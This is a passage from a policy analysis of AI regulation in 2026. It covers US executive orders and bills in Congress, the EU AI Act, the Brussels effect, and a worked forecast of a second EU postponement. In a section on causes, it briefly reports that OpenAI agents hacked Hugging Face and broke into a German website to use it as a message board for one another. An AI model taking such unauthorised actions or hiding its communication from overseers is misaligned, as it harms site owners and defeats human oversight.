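That summer, however, the administration restricted who could use new AI models. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Two weeks later the administration let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. That same day OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said it shouldn't become the default, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). One anonymous source told CNBC that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval.

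The order's ban on licensing can legally coexist with export controls. The ban limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including the power to control exports. An export control can act as a ban on release if the developer cannot quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

Critics from different political camps have reached the same conclusion as Transformer. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the system in June as de facto involuntary licensing. Transformer is right about how the government treated at least three models in June, but it would be wrong to conclude that every new model needs approval. Most of the public evidence comes from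 June and July.

A licensing law would normally set out the tests a model must pass, how long the review may take and how a developer can appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the existing system as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions, which developers can't plan for. A president can also drop the system at any time without asking Congress.

### Three bills and a leaked draft

All three main bills in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which *Politico* published in October.

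| Proposal | Who tests the models? | How could the government stop one? | Overrides stronger state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in December | Independent organisations | By blocking it | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval it needs before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By order of the commerce secretary | No |
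| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Yes, for laws on frontier AI |

The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest, would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and the amount of computing power or other inputs used to build them. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when a model harms outsiders by doing something its developer never intended.

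Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the main rules would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The act is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would hurt its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft wouldn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, expects evaluators to compete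 by offering "the least bothersome audits". Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic said its wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to revise it.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any of these bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

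### What caused the turn?

A demonstrated danger best explains the June order. Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and its tests cover only the skill that had made Mythos alarming. If officials had mainly been responding to voters or copying the states, they would probably have included tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons or harm to children.

The administration's concerns widened as more incidents came to light. After the Hugging Face hack, the public learned in September that other OpenAI agents had broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI's executives had known for weeks, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). The following month, the Super Intelligence Force asked for advice on biology and control of models as well as hacking. Some Republicans in Congress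 also moved toward oversight. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles most AI bills, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

Public opinion does not explain the timing well. Gallup found in the spring of 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if those rules slowed development, yet the administration was removing rules at the time. Popular support may have made it easier for the administration to act after Mythos.

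The midterm elections explain the accord better than they explain the June order, since Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started with more than $100 million to fight AI regulation, reported no new donations in the quarter before the elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that groups supporting safety rules had become major donors by then. But the administration set its deadlines a month after the elections, so it wasn't only looking for votes.

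State law had more influence on Congress than on the White House. The June House draft copied many of the states' definitions, and its sponsors could win support from companies that wanted one set of rules instead of several. The June order has little in common with SB 53, which makes companies publish information but doesn't give the government early access to anything.

There is little sign that foreign rules pushed the White House towards oversight. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers two months after the June order, in which the White House boasts of refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Foreign competition was more of an argument against oversight. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned "This is how you lose the AI race" when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that nearly matched the best American ones.

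### Did American lawmakers borrow from the EU?

SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both make developers of the most advanced models report serious incidents and explain how they manage severe risks. Lawmakers worried about the same dangers could come up with these requirements independently, so shared unusual details are better evidence of borrowing.

The details of SB 53 seem to have American origins. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the reporting threshold in Biden's order, not the EU's lower one, and the FRONTIER Act uses it too (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 exempts smaller developers by revenue and defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries. It also grew out of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, before the EU had drafted its code.

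The EU may have helped indirectly. Most of the large American developers had signed its code about two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so, like the German carmakers, they had less reason to fight a similar law elsewhere. But Anthropic, which backed SB 53, had published a safety framework in 2023 and might have supported the law anyway.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* looks for lessons in both state and foreign rules, so people writing federal bills can at least draw on the EU's example. But the bills' boldest ideas have closer models in the United States than in the EU. Federal inspectors already work inside nuclear power plants and the largest banks, much as the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would go further than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model.

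### A loosening of less than 17 months

Trump signed his own order between 16 and 17 months after revoking Biden's. That is far less than the 11 years London took to follow New York on stockbrokers' commissions.

A simple calculation shows how much of a slow response an observer would miss. Suppose that a government which is going to follow the United States has a probability *p* of doing so in any year. After *t* years, the share of such governments that have followed is

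1 − (1 − p)^t

With p = 20% and t = 1.37 years, the share is 26%. If eight governments were all going to follow eventually, only about two would have done so by June 2026. That outcome would look the same as one in which two governments followed quickly and the other six never would. Governments may also have held back because they expected a reversal, since one president can easily revoke another's order.

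American law didn't loosen uniformly in those months either. By January 2026, SB 53 required the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, a public and enforceable duty they hadn't had under Biden. Foreign governments looking at the law itself would have found less deregulation to copy or fear than Trump's speeches suggested.

Foreign governments can hardly copy the return to oversight either, because they haven't seen the framework behind it. In August it was unclear whether any of them could count as trusted partners with early access to models (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). In October it was still uncertain whether the framework even lets developers share models with foreign governments (Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026)). The most visible event for people abroad had been the sudden loss of Fable 5, which Dean Ball, another former Trump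 adviser, took as a sign that officials no longer cared about their own strategy for exporting AI (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)).

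## What can be forecast about AI safety rules abroad?

In February 2025, the geopolitical forecasting company Stratfor predicted AI policy more accurately for Europe than for the United States. Its *The Future of AI Regulation Under the West's New Leadership* (2025) predicted that the EU might partly rethink its AI rules, but that divisions among its members would preserve some safety provisions. The Digital Omnibus roughly matched this prediction. Stratfor also expected the Trump administration to keep its "strongly pro-innovation" policy, which it did for 15 months, until the order of June 2026.

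### Would the Brussels effect survive?

Bartram and Witney published *Will Trump 2.0 Kill off the Brussels Effect?* (2025) two months after Trump returned to office. Bradford wrote in August 2025 that the effect "could at least partly hold" for AI. In *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), she argued that American developers would have to obey European rules to keep European customers. She also thought European lawmakers would suffer politically if they gave in to Trump.

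Bradford was right about general-purpose models. Most large American developers signed the EU's code, and the EU kept the rules behind it. But two of her examples of what the AI Act restricts, hiring and credit decisions, fall under the high-risk rules, and three months later the Commission proposed delaying those rules. She had warned of "threats from within", meaning the European companies and lawmakers who wanted looser rules after Draghi's report. Their pressure probably did more to delay the rules than pressure from Washington did. But she gave no probabilities, and almost any outcome would fit her prediction that the effect could "partly" hold.

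Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), was more pessimistic. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, while Britain, Japan and several others preferred lighter rules. Bologa blamed the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before launch. This described Britain and Japan well, but Canada's bill had already died, and Vietnam, which Bologa didn't discuss, passed a risk-based law in December 2025.

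Bologa also suggested that a "headline-grabbing failure" of AI could lead governments to use the EU's AI Act as a template. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the most prominent response outside Europe was Trump's voluntary accord with six companies, which drew little on the Act.

Some essays on the subject contain more advice than prediction. Charles Mok's November 2025 essay for the European Liberal Forum, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, urges Europe to move beyond exporting regulation. That may be good advice, but it can't be checked against later events the way a forecast can.

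Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet*, from June 2026, is easier to test. It predicts that the Brussels effect will reverse between 2026 and 2028, as countries that copied EU drafts loosen their own versions. It gives no probability for this forecast, but it lists events that would count against it, such as another country adopting stricter AI rules than the EU's in 2026 or 2027.

Lawyers who followed particular bills made narrower predictions. At the end of 2025, JD Supra's *On the Eighth Day of Data… AI Regulation* expected Britain's AI bill in May 2026 at the earliest, and the government then left it out of that year's programme. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* did better in early 2026. The Council and the Parliament had both drafted fixed start dates for the high-risk rules, while the Commission had proposed a flexible plan, and IAPP reasoned that two institutions might prevail against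 one. The final law uses the dates in those drafts.

### What forecasting platforms predicted

Users of forecasting platforms estimate the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, using written rules for what counts. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, while Manifold users bet play money.

Whether a forecast is right can depend as much on the rules for what counts as on the event itself. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is a market on whether Washington will impose a new safety requirement on private companies in 2026. It stood at 37% in January, when very few people had bet, and at 26% by May. In July, after Trump had signed his order on frontier models, the Metaculus question with the same title was still at only 21%, from 820 forecasters. The order requests early access from developers but doesn't require it, so it doesn't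 seem to count, although someone who had simply predicted a return to oversight would have been right.

In May 2026, a small Manifold market, *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, put the chance of formal action against a leading developer that year at 63%. Its rules count a formal request for information, so the requests the AI Office sent from August onwards are enough for a yes. A question that required a fine would have resolved no on the same events.

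Some of the correct forecasts were easy, because anyone who always answers "no" when asked whether a new AI law will arrive by a near date will look skilled for a while. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* gave a 1% chance of an American AI law before 2026, but that was the last figure before the question closed. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) ended at 16% for publication before 25 May 2024, and the Act was published that July.

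Forecasts about treaties are harder to reconcile. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance of both countries joining a treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. But a list of related questions in Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency* showed a 66% chance that an international agency would oversee transformative AI before 2030. Other countries could set up an agency without the United States or China, but it would have little to oversee, so at least one of these figures is probably far off.

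### What went wrong

Forecasters often treated American policy as fixed. Bradford asked whether Europe would resist Washington as it deregulated, and Stratfor expected deregulation to continue. Neither said what Europe would do if Washington reversed that policy.

They also treated "regulation" as one thing that could only rise or fall. In a single law, the EU postponed its rules on hiring software, kept its rules on general-purpose models and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A forecast that Europe would "hold its ground" or "retreat" therefore can't clearly be judged right or wrong.

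How far a rule had got by January 2025 was a better guide to where a country was heading than the unfinished bills that Bradford and Bologa both counted. South Korea's AI law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models had passed by then, and both later started on time. The EU's high-risk rules had also passed but did not start on time. Britain's promised bill and Brazil's, which had passed only one chamber, still haven't become law. Japan is an exception, because its parliament passed a law that had been only a panel's recommendation a few months earlier.

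### Will the EU postpone its high-risk rules again?

A better forecast names one rule, one date and a clear test. One example is whether, before 2 December 2027, the EU will publish a law that further postpones the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit. A delay only for products such as medical devices wouldn't count, and neither would lenient inspections. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updated in October 2026, still lists the current dates.

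The next step is to find similar cases. Bank capital rules are the closest in the earlier comparison, because regulators had agreed on them but hadn't yet applied them. The EU and Britain both postponed some of these rules twice. Two well-known cases can't provide a reliable rate, especially since people remember repeated delays better than rules that take effect after a single delay. Suppose that 40% of rules postponed once are postponed again. That figure, like all the probabilities and multipliers below, is invented to illustrate the method.

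The forecast then needs adjusting for the ways AI differs from banking. This is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 40% equals odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Each difference multiplies the odds by a number above 1 if it makes a delay more likely, or below 1 if it makes a delay less likely.

| Feature | Comparison with the EU's bank rules | Multiplier | Odds afterwards | Probability |
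|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.67 | 40% |
| Firm mobility | A bank can book a trade in New York, but a company that sells hiring software in Europe must obey EU rules wherever it is based | 0.6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Cross-border harm | Lax American rules on hiring software harm fewer Europeans than lax bank rules, so the EU has less reason to hold firm | 1.2 | 0.48 | 32% |
| Market size | The same | 1 | 0.48 | 32% |
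| Law already in force | Neither set of rules had started | 1 | 0.48 | 32% |
| Readiness | Standards and national authorities are late | 1.5 | 0.72 | 42% |
| Procedure | The Commission could postpone the bank rules itself, but the AI rules need a new law | 0.5 | 0.36 | 26% |

Governments find it easier to postpone rules that haven't started. The 40% already reflects this because the bank rules hadn't started either, so the multiplier for law already in force is 1 to avoid counting the effect twice.

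The evidence on readiness is mixed. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities as of June 2026. The EU had not published any of the official standards as of May, according to Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026). The central database of high-risk systems also seems to have been delayed until the second half of 2027, based on a Euractiv article quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. But some governments will presumably use the extra 16 months to prepare.

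Timing makes a second postponement harder. The Omnibus took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to taking effect. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another delay by about 27 March 2027. A law that changed only the dates could pass faster, since much of the earlier dispute was about other matters. Negotiations broke down in April 2026 over products that already had their own safety laws, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

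Finding a majority for a second delay would probably be easier. In March 2026 the Parliament adopted its version of the Omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). A second delay would probably also come with some warning. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) reported in June 2025 that officials were considering the first delay, five months before they proposed it.

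The 26% figure is based on American policy staying roughly as it is, so the last adjustment is for possible changes to that policy. The multipliers for this adjustment are close to 1 because American policy probably had little to do with the first postponement.

| American policy in 2027 | Chance of this policy | Multiplier | Chance that the EU postpones again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding frontier law | 10% | 0.8 | 22.4% |
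| Voluntary accords | 75% | 1 | 26.5% |
| New loosening | 15% | 1.3 | 31.9% |

The overall chance is the average of the last column, weighted by how likely each policy is:

0.10 × 22.4% + 0.75 × 26.5% + 0.15 × 31.9% = 26.9%

On these numbers, the chance of a second postponement is about 27%. Learning which policy Washington will choose would move the forecast by about five percentage points at most. News about the standards could move it much further. Under voluntary accords, the chance would be 14% if the standards were ready by the spring of 2027 and the readiness multiplier fell to 0.7, and 42% if they were badly late and the multiplier rose to 3.

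The starting assumption matters just as much. If only 20% of postponed rules are postponed again, the same adjustments give a forecast of 12%, and if 60% are, they give 45%. The first step in improving this forecast is therefore to count what happened to other EU laws after a first delay.

### If Congress passes a binding frontier law

In August 2025, before the return to oversight, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35% chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Several bills now before Congress or in draft would require such checks, but Trump could veto them.

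If the United States passed a law on frontier models, the EU would probably keep its own rules for general-purpose models and accept some American test results as evidence that developers comply with them. The EU's high-risk rules would hardly change, because the American law wouldn't address uses such as hiring software.

If Washington required a test, Britain and Canada would be more likely to act than they are now. British ministers would have less reason to fear that a similar law would leave the country without access to the best models. South Korea could start enforcing its existing frontier duties, since its suspension of fines may end as early as January 2027.

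China is harder to predict. The models of an AI race suggest that a close rival would partly match a slowdown by American developers, but only if it could see that they had really slowed down. China would probably start by requiring tests before public release, which its regulators can do without a new law, and would not limit training. If the United States passed a law that didn't limit training and China limited it within a year, this forecast would have badly underestimated China's willingness to restrain its own developers.

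### If Washington stays with voluntary accords

This path is the most likely for 2027 because it needs no vote in Congress. The EU would continue to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and its high-risk rules would more likely than not start in December 2027. China would add more rules for consumer services, especially those that children use, and keep its guidance on frontier risks voluntary.

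Mid-sized countries would mostly sign testing agreements with developers and pass narrow laws on subjects such as deepfakes. Their governments could tell voters they were doing as much as Washington. A British law requiring frontier developers to test their models would contradict this forecast if it came before any similar American law.

A treaty between the United States and China would be unlikely. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI. Before officials met in September, the Center for American Progress warned against expecting a treaty from the meeting, and none came. If the two governments agreed on a common safety test by the end of 2027, they would be cooperating more closely than expected on this path.

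### If Washington loosens again

Even if Trump abandoned the accord, or Congress overrode the state laws on frontier models without replacing them, the EU would probably keep its written rules for general-purpose models, as it did in 2025. The AI Office might investigate American companies more cautiously, particularly if Trump threatened new tariffs. But the EU could also retaliate. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* points to the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that gives it broad powers to take countermeasures against foreign economic pressure. If the EU used it to defend the AI Act, European resistance would be stronger than forecast here.

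China would have little to copy. It might speed up its security assessments of chatbots but would keep its controls on political content. Britain and Canada would put off general AI laws again, and South Korea might extend its suspension of fines.

Some mid-sized countries would also strengthen defensive rules, such as DNA screening. Looser American rules would then have provoked stricter ones abroad, though not ones that slow down AI developers. If several American allies instead put new limits on their own frontier developers and cited lax American rules as the reason, the backlash would be much stronger than the evidence so far suggests.

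### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Several dates for checking these forecasts are already known. For example, the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act fits with other product laws, according to CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Date | Event | What would count against the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2027 | South Korea can end its suspension of fines | It extends the suspension after Congress passes a binding law, or ends it just after Washington loosens again |
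| First quarter of 2027 | The Commission completes its review of EU digital laws | It proposes to cut the safety duties for general-purpose models, which all three paths assume will stay |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on overlapping product laws are due | The Commission misses the date, which would make another delay to the product rules more likely |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses such as hiring | The EU has postponed them again, and officials give American policy as the main reason |
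| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for products such as medical devices | The EU has postponed them to match looser American rules |
| End of 2028 | Britain, Canada and South Korea have had time to respond to any American law passed in 2027 | None has proposed or begun to enforce a binding rule for frontier models |

A second postponement wouldn't prove the 27% estimate wrong, because events with that probability happen about one time in four. We would learn more from the reasons for the delay. If the Commission blamed late standards, that would support the view that American policy matters little here. If drafts or letters showed that officials were waiting for Washington, as bank regulators did, the multipliers for American policy should be further from 1.

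Government inaction would be harder to learn from. If Congress didn't pass a law until December 2027, and followers acted at the 20% yearly rate assumed earlier, four out of five still wouldn't have acted a year later. The end-of-2028 test would therefore be weak, even though it requires only that at least one of three governments has proposed a rule or begun to enforce one.
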